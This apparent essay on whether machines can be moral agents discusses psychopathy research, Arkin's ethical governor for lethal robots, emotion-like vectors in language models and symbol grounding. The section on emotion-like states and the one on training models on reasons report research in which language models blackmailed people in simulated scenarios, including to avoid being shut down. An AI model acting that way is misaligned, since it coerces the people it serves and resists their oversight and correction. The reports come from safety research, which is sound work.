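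In 1995 the psychologist James Blair gave this task to twenty patients in secure psychiatric hospitals, ten with high scores on a standard checklist for psychopathy and ten with low scores. The high scorers hardly distinguished between the two kinds of rule. They were also less likely to mention harm to the victim, according to the philosopher John Danaher's account for IEET, an institute for the ethics of technology. They tended to treat breaches of etiquette like hitting, rather than the reverse, and to say that no transgression was acceptable, whoever allowed it.

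Blair thought the underlying problem was emotional. A child who hits another child usually sees the victim cry, and finds this so unpleasant that it works as a punishment. *Neurobiological basis of psychopathy* explains that the child learns to associate hitting with distress, and that people with psychopathy have severe difficulty with this kind of learning. But Blair's results may have a simpler explanation. Men in a secure hospital have good reason to sound strict about rules, and a patient who condemns everything will also fail to distinguish moral from conventional violations.

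Eyal Aharoni, Walter Sinnott-Armstrong and Kent Kiehl designed a version that made this strategy useless. In *Can psychopathic offenders discern moral wrongs?* (2012), they told 109 prisoners with varying degrees of psychopathy that half the acts on a list were moral transgressions and asked them to say which. Overall psychopathy scores did not predict how well the prisoners performed, though intelligence and some psychopathic traits did. This result removes much of the support for saying that psychopaths can't tell moral wrongs from other kinds, though it doesn't prove that they understand morality normally.

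People with psychopathic traits seem to have weaker moral concern. *Disparities in the moral intuitions of criminal offenders* (Aharoni, Antonenko and Kiehl, 2011) reports that, among 222 male prisoners, those with higher psychopathy scores gave less support to preventing harm and to fairness. They did not differ in the same way on loyalty, purity or respect for authority. *Beyond Trolleyology* describes a study that asked some people whether they personally found an action acceptable and others whether society would. The results suggest that psychopathic traits affect both what people think society condemns and their own standards.

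The results also depend on the choice of test. *The Association Between Callous–Unemotional Traits, Externalizing Problems, and Gender* cites a study in which psychopathic offenders judged moral dilemmas just as other people did. But *Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm* argues that such dilemmas test abstract principles, which a person can work out without feeling for the victim. Its participants judged causing physical harm and causing emotional distress separately, and psychopathic traits affected their judgments.

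None of these studies can test Véliz's third premise, because psychopaths, unlike zombies, feel pain, boredom and anger. Véliz claims only that sentience is necessary for moral agency, and she cites evidence that the more callous psychopaths tend to tolerate more pain. Semler thinks psychopaths may simply be bad moral agents, or that their trouble may come from poor self-control rather than a lack of empathy.

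Still, the studies suggest that a person can know which acts are wrong even if authorities allow them, yet give that knowledge little weight. A machine's ability to sort wrongs correctly would therefore reveal very little about how it would treat anyone. Amy DeBaets (2014), in *Can a Robot Pursue the Good?*, argues that a moral machine would need empathy but not humanlike consciousness. Her idea of empathy includes recognising others' needs, valuing them and being able to tell a toddler from a magazine rack when rushing to help. Psychologists distinguish such "cognitive" empathy, representing what another person feels, from "affective" empathy, sharing the feeling. Psychopaths are often good at cognitive empathy and poor at affective empathy, so a designer who gave a machine only the cognitive kind would need another way to make the machine act on it.

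### Fear, revenge and pity

The case against emotion is strong in war. Frightened soldiers shoot too early, and angry ones take revenge. DeBaets quotes Arkin, who says that "Fear and hysteria are always latent in combat" and that robots need not suffer from them. At the checkpoint, a soldier who fears a trick may fire while the man is still 100 metres away. A robot could let him come within ten metres, because the army would lose only a robot if it was a trick.

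Christof Heyns, then the United Nations expert on unlawful killings, drew the opposite conclusion from the fact that a machine has no life to lose. In a 2013 report to the UN Human Rights Council, he wrote that machines "lack morality and mortality" and should therefore not have the power of life and death over people. He thought that someone who decides to kill should have to take in the loss of each life. People plausibly do this better if they know they will die too.

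But mortality by itself seems to matter less than feeling. In Homer's *Iliad*, the goddess Thetis cannot die, yet she understands what it means that her son Achilles soon will. A drone operator thousands of miles from his target is mortal but in no danger, and he may or may not grasp what he is doing. Unlike a gun, Thetis feels grief. So Heyns's point is strongest as a version of the argument from feeling, and it is open to the same doubts about whether one must feel a loss to understand it.

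*Crimes of Dispassion* (Renic and Schwarz, 2023) quotes another of Heyns's objections, that someone facing a machine has no chance of "appealing to the humanity of the enemy". A man who signalled his surrender incorrectly might still hope that a soldier would take pity on him, though he would be safer with the machine if the soldier's friend had died that morning.

Renic and Schwarz accept that rage and fear have caused many atrocities. They object that people who defend autonomous weapons on these grounds forget the atrocities committed coldly. In the Second Boer War, the British commander Herbert Kitchener organised drives against guerrillas like a sporting shoot and measured success by a weekly "bag" of killed, captured and wounded. His troops also cleared civilians from the countryside. Such systems put people into fixed categories and gave them little chance to show they were innocent.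 According to Renic and Schwarz, autonomous weapons do the same and also weaken their users' sense of responsibility.

A defender of these weapons can reply that the historical record concerns people. Kitchener's men could feel pity, and the system helped them ignore it, whereas a gun has none. The sweeps were wrong mainly because of what Kitchener ordered. If he had ordered his men to spare civilians and they had obeyed without feeling, more civilians would have survived. A lack of feeling therefore doesn't make atrocity likely unless someone gives the machine cruel or careless instructions.

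This is a good answer to the idea that dispassion is itself the danger, but it doesn't answer the whole argument, because people will give the machines their instructions. A commander who wants a massacre has to find soldiers willing to carry it out, and some may refuse or even resist, as Thompson did at My Lai. With a hundred guns that carry out any order, the commander needs far fewer willing people. A designer could program the guns to reject unlawful orders, but the commander might be able to have that program removed. So using guns without feelings would probably lead to fewer crimes of panic and revenge, but also to less resistance to planned crimes. Whether civilians would be safer overall depends on which kind of crime is more common in a particular army, and on how often soldiers refuse.

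### Emotion-like states in language models

People who debate the use of such machines as weapons usually assume that a machine has nothing like an emotion unless a designer adds it, as Arkin proposed to do with a variable for guilt. Recent research weakens this assumption for systems that learn from human writing.

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, studied Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model made by their employer, Anthropic. They had it write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotion words, such as "calm" and "desperate". They then averaged the model's internal activity on the stories for each emotion and subtracted the average across all the emotions. The result for each emotion was a "vector", a list of numbers describing a characteristic pattern of activity. These patterns responded to more than emotional words.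 When a user reported taking a painkiller for a sore back, the patterns changed as the dose rose from safe to dangerous, even though the rest of the message stayed almost the same.

The researchers also tested whether the patterns affect what the model does. They asked it to choose between pairs from a list of 64 activities and rated each activity by how often it won, using the method chess federations use to rate players. Being trusted with something important scored 2,465, while helping to defraud elderly people scored 583. They then steered the model by adding a vector to its internal activations while it processed some of the activities. Adding the "blissful" vector raised the ratings of those activities by 212 points on average, and adding the "hostile" vector lowered them by 303.

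Steering also changed more worrying behaviour. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, by the psychologists Goldenberg and Gross (2026), reports that the model used blackmail in 22% of runs of a simulated office scenario. The rate rose to 72% when the researchers strengthened "desperate" and suppressed "calm", and fell to zero when they did the opposite.

Similar patterns exist in other models. *Emotions Where Art Thou* (2025) found that they are consistent across languages, and *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026) used them to change the behaviour of models thousands of times smaller than the largest ones. This control is often crude. In *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026), steering towards joy left the text fluent, but steering towards anger produced mostly garbled profanity.

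These experiments show that a language model can contain states that affect its behavior in some of the ways emotions do, including harmful ways. A designer therefore can't assume that a weapon controlled by such a model would be dispassionate, since something like desperation might distort its choices as fear distorts a soldier's. *How emotions affect LLMs*, a commentary from Stanford's Luo Lab, suggests that a kind of psychiatric monitoring could be useful for these models.

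The emotion patterns in the model don't show that it feels anything, as Sofroniew and colleagues say plainly. Representing fear helps a system predict text, because frightened people write differently from calm ones. The patterns respond to whichever emotion is relevant at that point in the text, whether it belongs to the user or to a character in a story. The researchers also think the same method would work for concepts such as hunger, and a pattern for hunger would hardly show that the model was hungry.

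Goldenberg and Gross think even the researchers' phrase "functional emotions" claims too much. In people, fear narrows attention, speeds up decisions and lasts for a while, whereas they see only a change in Claude's output. They add that human emotions have no consistent signature in the brain, so a consistent pattern for fear in the model looks more like the concept of fear than fear itself. This argument is less convincing, because they also say that emotions need not take any particular physical form, and a machine might produce the same effects in a more uniform way. The first argument is harder to answer, though Sofroniew and colleagues point out that the model can look back at earlier parts of a conversation, which may let an emotion-like state have lasting effects without lasting activity.

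More experiments could settle much of this disagreement, since researchers can check whether a pattern reorganises how a model processes everything else. But Goldenberg and Gross do not require conscious feeling for emotion, so a model could fully meet their standard and Véliz could still say that it had no idea what fear is like.

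## How have designers tried to make machines act ethically?

Most designers have tried to make a machine's actions match standards that people already accept, a narrower task than settling the philosophical debate about feeling. They have usually written these standards as rules. Among the 48 ethical machines that Tolmeijer and colleagues surveyed, logical reasoning was the most common technique, and only about one in ten machines relied purely on learning. None relied solely on virtue ethics, which starts from good character, probably because character is hard to program.

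The best-known set of rules is in Ronald Arkin's ethical governor, software that checks a robot's proposed lethal action before the robot can carry it out. Arkin, of the Georgia Institute of Technology, published the design in a 2007 report. In *Ethics of Autonomous Military Robots* (2008), the security writer Bruce Schneier quoted the report's summary, in which Arkin called these first steps "very preliminary and subject to major revision". By 2009 Arkin's group had a prototype running in simulation, with funding from the US Army.

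### A gate in front of the weapon

Arkin named his ethical governor after the device that kept James Watt's steam engines within safe limits. In *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems*, Arkin, Ulam and Wagner describe the software as a "bolt-on component" between the robot's ordinary control program and the machinery that moves and fires. If the control program selects a shot, the governor either allows it or replaces it with a nonlethal response. When the governor blocks a shot, it also reports which rule the shot would have broken, so that the planning software can search for another plan and the human operator knows what happened.

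The check has five steps:

1. Recognition software puts each possible target in a class, such as "combatant", and attaches a figure for how certain it is. If the figure is below a threshold that people set before the mission, the robot may not fire, though it can move to get a better look.
2. An "evidence generator" turns what the robot has detected into short statements, such as "the target is inside the kill zone" or "the target is near a hospital". It does this afresh each time the control program proposes an action.
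3. An interpreter compares these statements with the prohibitions. If a single prohibition applies, the governor blocks the shot.
4. The interpreter then looks for an obligation to fire. At least one must apply, so the robot never shoots merely because nothing forbids it.
5. A "collateral damage estimator" chooses the weapon and the point of release, or blocks the shot if every choice would do too much harm.

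Each rule is a record with several fields. One field marks it as a prohibition or an obligation, another describes it in plain English for the operator, and another states when it applies in a form the program can use. For example, the rule that protects cultural property applies when the robot has identified the target and the target is close to a cultural landmark. Prohibitions from the laws of war go into long-term memory, and the design requires two-key permission to change them. Rules of engagement, the orders that tell troops when to use force on a particular mission, go into short-term memory.

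In the last step, a person rated the target's military importance from 1 to 5, and the prototype used a table to convert the rating into a limit on harm to civilians and their property.

| Importance of the target | Most civilian harm the governor accepts |
|---|---|
| 1 | None |
| 2 | Low |
| 3 or 4 | Medium |
| 5 | High |

The estimator begins with the most effective weapon and tries each position from which it would destroy the target. It rejects positions that break a prohibition and picks the least destructive of those that remain. If that one exceeds the limit, the estimator moves on to a weaker weapon. In the prototype, a 500-pound bomb had a 90% chance of destroying a small convoy but could hurt civilians up to 2,000 feet away, while a missile had a 20% chance but could hurt civilians only within 20 feet. The designers made these numbers up for the demonstration. The search is based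 on Walzer's argument that soldiers must not intend civilian deaths and must also actively try to reduce them.

### A funeral and a taxi

For the demonstrations, the group set the control program to propose attacking every enemy it identified, so that only the governor could prevent an attack. In one demonstration, an uncrewed aircraft finds enemy soldiers attending a funeral inside a kill zone. The governor blocks the attack because the funeral is in a cemetery, which counts as a cultural landmark.

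In the other, a convoy has stopped with a hospital to its west, a crowded apartment building to its north and a parked taxi to its south. A mission rule requires the aircraft to attack convoys. The estimator rejects release positions that would damage the hospital and eventually finds one that spares both buildings but may kill the people in the taxi. The governor then permits the attack.

The program applied its rules as its designers intended. But the simulation supplied the facts, so the demonstrations are no evidence that a real aircraft could have identified what was happening on the ground. They also show that a program can reach a good verdict for a very different reason than a person would. A person might spare the soldiers because they are burying a friend, but the governor blocked the attack because of where they were standing. None of the rules in the demonstration would have protected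 the same funeral in an open field. Attacking it there might well have been lawful, so this isn't a fault in a system meant to enforce the law, but it would matter a good deal if anyone took the verdict as a sign of respect for mourners.

### The governor at the checkpoint

Suppose an army installs a gun with this governor at the checkpoint from the invented case and sets the certainty threshold at 0.95. The man approaches, holding his rifle by the barrel. The recognition software assigns a certainty of 0.97 to his being a combatant, and he is in fact an enemy soldier. The evidence generator records that the gun has identified him and that he is inside the kill zone. A prohibition forbids firing at anyone who has surrendered, but there is no statement that this man has, so it doesn't apply. A mission rule orders the gun to stop armed men who approach. No civilians are nearby, and the gun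 fires.

If the statement "the target has surrendered" is added and nothing else changes, the governor blocks the shot. Under the published procedure, it then treats the man as a noncombatant and tells friendly troops to take him prisoner, as a good soldier would.

The man dies in the first version because the evidence generator, which runs before the governor applies any rule, didn't classify his grip and slow walk as "surrendered". The rule itself is not at fault. The certainty threshold can't save him either, because it protects a farmer whom the software might mistake for a soldier, and this man is a soldier. Better recognition would only increase the system's calculated certainty that the gun may shoot.

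Arkin and colleagues acknowledged that they were assuming a robot could tell targets apart accurately. They conceded that this was beyond the technology of the time in most situations, but expected machines to overtake people eventually because machines can use more sensors and process more data. In *Twenty seconds to comply*, the philosopher Robert Sparrow (2015) called the recognition of surrender by autonomous weapons a "profound but so far little-studied problem". Armies could perhaps agree on a signal that machines can read, such as a radio beacon, but a soldier who had lost his beacon would be no better off than the man at the checkpoint.

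The difficulty isn't limited to weapons. By Tolmeijer and colleagues' count, about three in four ethical machines need a person to prepare their input in some way. Arkin later adapted the governor for people with Parkinson's disease, who can lose the use of their facial muscles and seem cold to their carers. The rules came from occupational therapy guides, and the robot was to step in when, for example, patient and carer began shouting. In an interview published as *Technical challenges in machine ethics* (Weng, 2017), Arkin said of this work that "the hard part is recognizing when dignity is being abridged".

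Today's models that handle both images and text would probably do much better than any software of 2009 at suggesting that a man with a reversed rifle is surrendering. A designer could connect such a model to the governor, but then the model, which learned from examples, would do most of the difficult interpretation, and the rules would contribute little.

### A number called guilt

Arkin's group also built a component, the ethical adaptor, that acts after the robot has fired. It keeps a running total that the group called guilt, though they state that the robot doesn't feel any.

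After each attack, the robot compares the damage it finds with the damage it predicted. If the damage is worse than predicted by more than a set margin, the total goes up. An operator can also raise it by criticising the robot. The group adapted the formula from a psychological model of how likely people are to feel guilty. Leaving out two terms that play no part in their worked example, it is:

guilt = *a* × (∞ × friendly casualties + 1 × civilian casualties + 50 × excess civilian casualties + 25 × excess damage to buildings)

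"Excess" means more than the target's importance allowed. The factor *a* is 1 for an unimportant mission, 0.75 for one of medium importance and 0.5 for an important one.

In the example, an uncrewed helicopter on a mission of medium importance drops a bomb that is expected to harm no civilians. The bomb kills two and damages a building, and the program scores each kind of excess as one. There are no friendly casualties, so that term is zero, and the total is 0.75 × (2 + 50 + 25) = 57.75. This is over the limit for bombs, so the adaptor switches them off and the helicopter continues with missiles. A second attack kills more civilians and raises the total to its maximum of 100, so the adaptor switches off every weapon. The helicopter can still scout, but it can't fire again unless an operator overrides the adaptor or people review what happened.

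This seems a sensible safety device, because a machine whose predictions have just turned out badly wrong shouldn't go on using its largest bombs. The total also never falls during a mission. But it mainly measures how much worse the results were than predicted. If the helicopter had correctly predicted that two civilians would die, and the target had been important enough to allow it, the comparison after the attack would have added nothing to the total. A pilot in the same position might think about those two people for the rest of his life. The formula also halves the guilt for the same deaths when the mission is important, and a single casualty on the robot's own side raises the total to the maximum. The designers chose these weights arbitrarily, as illustrations, so anyone who used the formula in practice would still have to choose weights.

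### Learning from people's verdicts

In 1954 Norbert Wiener, a founder of the study of automatic control, described problems with both rules and learning. He wrote that a machine that makes decisions but can't learn will be "completely literal minded", while one that can learn "will in no way be obliged" to decide as we would have. Elke Schwarz quotes him in her chapter of *The Realities of Autonomous Weapons* (Bächle and Bareis, 2025). Arkin deliberately chose a machine of the literal-minded kind. He told Weng that his group didn't let the robot learn in the field because they feared it would start to generalise about whom to attack.

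Other designers let a program learn from experts. In the mid-2000s the computer scientist Michael Anderson and the philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson, with a colleague, built MedEthEx, which advised health workers on whether to accept a patient's refusal of treatment or try again to change the patient's mind. For each case, a person scored how far each option would respect the patient's autonomy, avoid harm and do good. The program inferred a general principle from these scores and an ethicist's verdicts. Roughly, the worker should try again if the patient's decision isn't fully autonomous and accepting it would either cause some harm or sacrifice a great deal of good.

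Nobody had written that principle into the program, and an ethicist can read and dispute it, which is an advantage. But someone still had to judge how autonomous a frightened patient's refusal was before the program could start.

Delphi was a language model that the Allen Institute for AI put online in October 2021. Its makers had trained it on about 1.7 million judgements by ordinary people about everyday situations. A visitor could type in almost any action and get a short verdict. Delphi classed killing a bear as wrong, killing a bear to save your child as all right, and setting off a nuclear bomb to save your child as wrong. It had no list of rules about bears or bombs, so it had evidently learned something from those judgements about how one consideration can override another.

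It wasn't clear what Delphi had learned. *The New York Times* reported that the psychologist Joseph Austerweil asked it whether he should kill one person to save 100 others, and the answer was yes. When he changed the number to 101, the answer was no. There are reasonable arguments for either answer, but none that makes the killing wrong because it would save one more person. Delphi was trained on verdicts, much like the one Eleanor's friend gave her about eating meat, and a verdict doesn't show which features of the case led to it.

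### Training on reasons

Companies once shaped the behavior of their language models mainly by having people rate sample answers. They now also write documents describing how the models should behave and use them in training. These documents differ in how much they leave to the model's judgment. In its Model Spec, which it revised several times in 2025, OpenAI ranks the sources of instructions so that users can't override the company's most basic rules. It also asks the model to consider what people mean by their instructions as well as the literal wording.

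Anthropic gave judgement a larger role in the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026. The company says that it generally prefers cultivating good values and judgement to imposing strict rules, and that it tries to explain the rules it does impose. It acknowledges that rules make conduct more predictable and are harder for a manipulative user to argue away, so it keeps a few absolute prohibitions, such as one on helping anyone make weapons that could kill large numbers of people.

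This looks much closer to what Hills wanted from moral education than Delphi's training was. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested at Anthropic whether reasons improve a model's conduct. In earlier tests using fictional dilemmas, models from several companies had sometimes done things like blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down, and one older Claude model had done so in up to 96% of runs. This was partly because most of the safety training consisted of conversations, while the dilemmas required the model to use software tools. In a shorter account of the work, also titled *Teaching Claude why*, Anthropic reports that when it repeated such training on a smaller model, the rate of misconduct fell only slightly and soon stopped falling.

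The researchers then trained a model on examples in which an AI resisted temptations similar to those in the test. Clauday's *Anthropic Says Teaching Why Beats Teaching What* reports that examples of good conduct alone lowered the blackmail rate from 22% to 15%. When the same examples included ethical deliberation, the rate fell to 3%.

Adding deliberation to otherwise identical conduct made this large difference. But Anthropic was testing its own product, and the examples with deliberation also contained more text. Comparing them with examples that had equally long but irrelevant deliberation would help show how much of the effect came from the reasons. Training on scenes like those in the test may also teach a model to behave well only in such scenes.

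Another experiment bears on that danger. Its training examples put the user in a dilemma, rather than the AI. According to Anthropic's description, quoted in skybrian's *Teaching Claude why*, the user could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or getting round someone's oversight, and the assistant gave advice. Clauday reports that three million tokens of this advice (a token is a word or part of a word) did as much good as 85 million tokens of examples that imitated the test. I find this more impressive than the fall to 3%, because the model learned from other people's problems and then behaved better when it faced its own, which is the kind of transfer to a new case that an examiner would look for.

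Anthropic concluded that demonstrations and principles work best together. Its newer models no longer blackmail anyone in this test, but, as The Jerusalem Post reported, the company still considers the problem unsolved.

Another experiment from Anthropic suggests why reasons might matter. Suppose a woman always buys the same local cheddar. You can't tell from her choice whether she buys it because it is cheap or because it is local, but you need to know which to predict what car she will buy. The researchers first trained models on documents that explained cheese preferences, with different values given as the explanation for different models. They then trained the models on identical examples of those preferences. Each model tended to follow the value in its own documents even in unrelated areas, such as art and transport. Models trained only on the documents carried the value over to these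 areas less well than models trained on both.

This is the problem of the two identical programs that learned "combatant" and "rifle" from the same photographs, and explaining the reasons partly solves it. If the documents explain that a man is protected because he has given up the fight, and that his grip only signals this, the model may also spare the wounded man beside the road. The cheese experiment is only a toy, and it shows equally well how a bad reason would spread, so whoever writes the explanations gains a lot of influence over situations they have never thought about.

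A model's conduct after such training doesn't settle whether it understands the reasons, or only writes and acts more like people who do.

### Is this still ethics?

Schwarz thinks much of this effort replaces moral questions with technical ones. In her chapter she argues that people who discuss autonomous weapons increasingly expect better design or a sufficiently careful calculation to settle moral questions. For example, the philosopher Eric Riesen argued in 2022 that armies have a moral duty to use such weapons because they spare soldiers physical, psychological and moral risk. He states the duty as a formula: if X orders Y to achieve a good goal, X must choose means that don't expose Y to needless risk, provided that these don't "violate the demands of justice" or make the world worse. Schwarz points out that nobody has said how to measure either condition, so the formula is less exact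 than it looks and leaves the difficult moral questions open.

The same complaint applies to the governor's table of acceptable harm, which permits "low" civilian harm for a target of importance 2. The people in the taxi might reasonably dispute that limit, but once it is set, finding a release position is a geometry problem.

Armies used numbers to make such decisions before they had robots, however. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American commanders needed the defence secretary's approval for any air strike that they expected to kill more than 30 civilians. That number was as arbitrary as anything in Arkin's prototype. The rule did at least leave the decision to a person who could refuse, though according to *The New York Times* he approved all of the more than 50 strikes that commanders proposed. Schwarz may therefore be right about how calculation affects moral thinking, but the problem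 may not be specific to machines.

She also describes what the calculations leave out. People are moral agents, she argues, because they live among others who can be hurt as they can, and who they expect will hold them to account for their decisions. A machine has no such relations, so a commander who hands it part of a decision makes it harder to say who was responsible. She borrows the term "agency laundering" for this. I think she is right that designers can't build accountability into the weapon, but they can make it easier or harder to trace. The governor does rather well here, since it records which rule applied and its design requires someone to accept responsibility before the robot may fire.

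Arkin replies to such critics that he promised much less than they suppose. He told Weng that an ethical robot is one that can comply with people's ethical and social norms, including the law. He said it was impossible at present to capture "all human morality", or even all the laws of war. His group therefore selected the rules relevant to a few narrow tasks, such as clearing a building or countering snipers, in wars between states, not against insurgents living among civilians. They meant the prototype as a proof of concept and never intended to put it into service.

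This is a fair answer to the complaint that the governor lacks moral insight, but it would be more convincing if the group had always kept to it. Arkin's definition of an ethical robot also includes adhering to "the same principles as an ethical person". Arkin and colleagues also contend that a robot that strictly obeys the laws of war "does indeed exhibit compassion", because so much compassion has gone into those laws. The same reasoning would imply that a cash machine exhibits fairness if it follows banking law.

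Anthropic can't give Arkin's reply, because it says that it wants judgement. Relying on judgement can make a bad decision harder to trace. If the governor lets a bomb kill the people in the taxi, an investigator can find the line in the table that allowed it and ask who approved that line, but there may be no such line when a model trained on reasons makes a bad decision in a situation that its constitution never mentions.

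## Can a machine understand what it processes?

Companies that train a model on reasons hope that it will grasp what the reasons mean. In *Information, Ethics, and Computers* (2004), Bernd Carsten Stahl largely set aside disputes about freedom and personhood and asked what a computer does with information. He thought that the computers of the time grasped no meaning at all, and that this alone stopped them from being moral agents.

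He also gave the computer an advantage by considering only "cognitivist" ethics, which holds that moral statements can be true or false. If there are moral truths, it might seem that a computer need only combine the right principle with the right facts. Stahl's argument against this goes roughly as follows:

1. To judge an action morally, an agent needs information about the situation, the norms that apply and the likely results.
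2. Information is data with meaning.
3. Every real situation contains endless data, so the agent has to pick out what matters morally, and no algorithm can decide beforehand what that is.
4. Only an agent that understands the situation can pick it out.
5. Computers process data without access to its meaning.
6. So computers can't make moral judgements.

In Stahl's example, he pushes an old lady off the pavement into the street. Nobody can tell from this whether he acted wrongly. Perhaps a skater was about to crash into her, or she had asked for a push, or he wanted a lorry to hit her. It may also matter whether she got across safely, whether a bird had startled him, and whether he had taken drugs that clouded his judgement. The colour of her coat presumably doesn't matter, but it would if somebody had paid him to kill a woman in a red coat. So a programmer can't just list the relevant facts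 and ignore the rest. Stahl thought people can tell which facts matter because they are in the situation and help to shape it.

Badea and Artus (2021), in *Morality, Machines, and the Interpretation Problem*, draw on Wittgenstein, as McDowell did, to make a similar point about moral rules. In an example from Plato, a friend who has lent you a knife wants it back so that he can kill someone. If you follow the rule that you should always repay your debts, you have to hand it over. Badea and Artus want designers to teach machines the values behind the rules, partly by showing instead of telling, and they don't conclude that machines can never be moral. So someone can accept Stahl's point about relevance but reject his conclusion.

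Stahl also drew on Wittgenstein when he denied that computers have access to meaning. Wittgenstein wrote that the meaning of a word is its use in the language. To understand moral words, a computer would have to take part in moral conversations, but it can't take part without already understanding the words. Children get round this by growing up among people who talk to them and correct them. Stahl thought a computer might do the same if it could learn, had a body and emotions, and could deal with people as an equal.

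He limited his claim to "the current state of computing" and said it would be hard to show that computers could never understand meaning.

### The man in the room

In "Minds, Brains, and Programs" (1980), the philosopher John Searle argued that no computer, however advanced, could understand anything merely by running a program.

Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines himself locked in a room with boxes of Chinese characters and a book of rules in English. People outside push in slips of paper with characters on them, and he uses the rules to choose which characters to push back, going only by their shapes. Although he doesn't know it, the slips contain stories and questions about them. One story might be about a man who storms out of a restaurant because his hamburger is burnt, and the question might be whether he ate it. The rules are so good that Searle's answers look like those of a native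 speaker. But he doesn't understand a word, and he argues that a computer running the same program wouldn't either, because it would have nothing that he lacks.

The best-known objection, the systems reply, is that the man is only one part of what answers the questions, and perhaps the man, the rules and the boxes together understand Chinese. A single nerve cell in a Chinese speaker's brain doesn't understand Chinese either, though the speaker does. Searle answered that he could memorise everything and do all the work in his head. The whole system would then be in him, he argued, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. A defender of the systems reply has to say that his head would then contain two minds, only one of which understands Chinese. This isn't obviously impossible, though it sounds absurd. Nobody has ever memorised such a program, so our intuitions about someone who had are weak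 evidence.

According to the robot reply, engineers could connect the program to the world by putting the computer in a robot with cameras and arms, so that its symbol for a hamburger had some connection with hamburgers. Searle answered first that anyone who asks for cameras and arms has conceded that running a program isn't enough. His second answer was that he could work inside the robot. Some of the slips would now come from a camera and some of his replies would move the arms, but to him they would look like all the others. If this robot stood at the checkpoint, he could look up a slip and push out the characters that lock the gun, sparing a man's life without knowing that there was a man.

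Stahl could accept the first answer, because a body and an upbringing are more than a program. The second answer proves less than it seems to, since it again concerns only the man's understanding, not the whole robot's. Searle thought that brains produce understanding through their particular biology, and he pointed out that a computer simulation of a rainstorm doesn't get anyone wet. But a computer simulation of someone adding up a bill does produce the total. Searle and his critics disagree about whether simulating understanding would likewise produce actual understanding, and the Chinese Room doesn't settle that.

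### A dictionary for someone who knows no words

In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad turned the discussion from understanding to meaning. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) explain in *The Vector Grounding Problem* that Searle asked whether a machine understands, whereas Harnad asked how a machine's symbols could mean anything without a person to interpret them, whether or not the machine understood them.

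Harnad imagined trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary entirely in Chinese, without knowing any other language. Each string of characters you look up leads only to more strings, never to anything in the world. He called this a merry-go-round. The symbol grounding problem is how to connect symbols to things in the world instead of only to other symbols.

Harnad's solution was to connect some symbols to the senses and define the others in terms of those. If a system can recognise horses and stripes, it can be told that a zebra is a horse with stripes, and then recognise the first zebra it sees. Harnad expected neural networks, which learn from examples, to do the recognising and pass the results to a program that handled symbols.

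Coelho Mollo and Millière object that this connects one kind of internal state to another. It doesn't explain how the sensory state comes to be about horses rather than about a pattern of light that horses often produce. The rifle detector that also responds to crutches at dusk has a camera, but it is still hard to say what its signal means. So a camera can't solve the problem by itself, though it may be part of a solution.

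### The octopus on the telegraph line

Language models revived Harnad's problem because most of their training consists of predicting text. A model represents each word, or part of a word, as a list of numbers called a vector, and training adjusts the numbers until the model predicts the next word well. Words that occur in similar contexts end up with similar vectors. The computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in 2020 that a system trained only on the form of language could not learn meaning, which they defined as the relation between expressions and what speakers intend to communicate with them.

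In Bender and Koller's thought experiment, two English speakers are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater telegraph cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen anything on land, but it learns which signals tend to follow which. It then cuts the cable and starts answering one of the castaways itself. It manages small talk, but when the castaway describes a coconut catapult and asks how to build one, Bender and Koller expect the octopus to fail, because it has no idea what coconuts or ropes are.

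Coelho Mollo and Millière note that language models often give plausible answers to this sort of question, so they retell the story with an octopus that the castaways might never detect. Many people still feel that its messages mean nothing except to the castaways. But the argument now rests on an intuition, like the one about the man in the room, because the lack of meaning no longer has the observable consequence it had in Bender and Koller's version. The octopus, however, had overheard only two people, whereas language models learn from much of what people have put on the internet.

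Another reply is that some of a word's meaning lies in its relations to other words, which a system can learn from text. Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill defended this view of language models in 2022. Someone who knows that bachelors are unmarried men knows a good deal about what "bachelor" means. This reply is more convincing for moral words than for words like "coconut". Suppose a person could point to men with their hands up but knew nothing about fighting, prisoners, trust or trickery. He wouldn't know what surrender is, and he would probably mistake a man who was stretching for one who was surrendering. A model trained on text has been exposed to thousands of the connections he is missing.

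Relations between words can't supply all of their meaning. Something else has to connect at least some of the words to things. A language could be just like English except that "left" means right and "right" means left. People who spoke it in a mirror image of our world would write exactly the same books as we do, so no amount of reading would show which language a book was in. Someone who lived in either world could tell from one labelled photograph of a hand.

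### Can training connect a model to the world?

Coelho Mollo and Millière think that training can connect a machine's internal states to the world. The peer-reviewed version of their paper, *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026), gives two conditions for an internal state to be about something in the world. The state must carry information about that thing, possibly through a long chain of causes, and a history of selection must have given it the function of carrying that information. Dretske and Millikan set similar conditions for the states of animals.

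They argue that language models can meet both conditions. People write about rainstorms because there are rainstorms, so text carries information about them. The connection is indirect, but so is most people's connection to quarks and ancient cities. The history of selection comes mainly from the later training in which companies adjust a model to be accurate and helpful. If that training keeps an internal state because it helps the model give true answers, the state has the function of tracking whatever makes those answers true.

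Predicting text may sometimes be enough without this later training. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small model on lists of moves in the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or a board. The researchers could still work out the position of the discs from the model's internal activity. When they altered that activity as if a disc had changed colour, the model predicted moves that were legal on the altered board. The model seems to have developed internal states that tracked the squares because they helped it to predict the next move.

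A body is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for meaning. In a blog post also called *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière say that a language model attached to a robot gains no new meanings from the robot's movements unless those movements play a part in its training. Some recent robots learn this way, from images, instructions and their own movements together, which makes them better candidates for Stahl's embodied learner than a chatbot merely attached to a robot.

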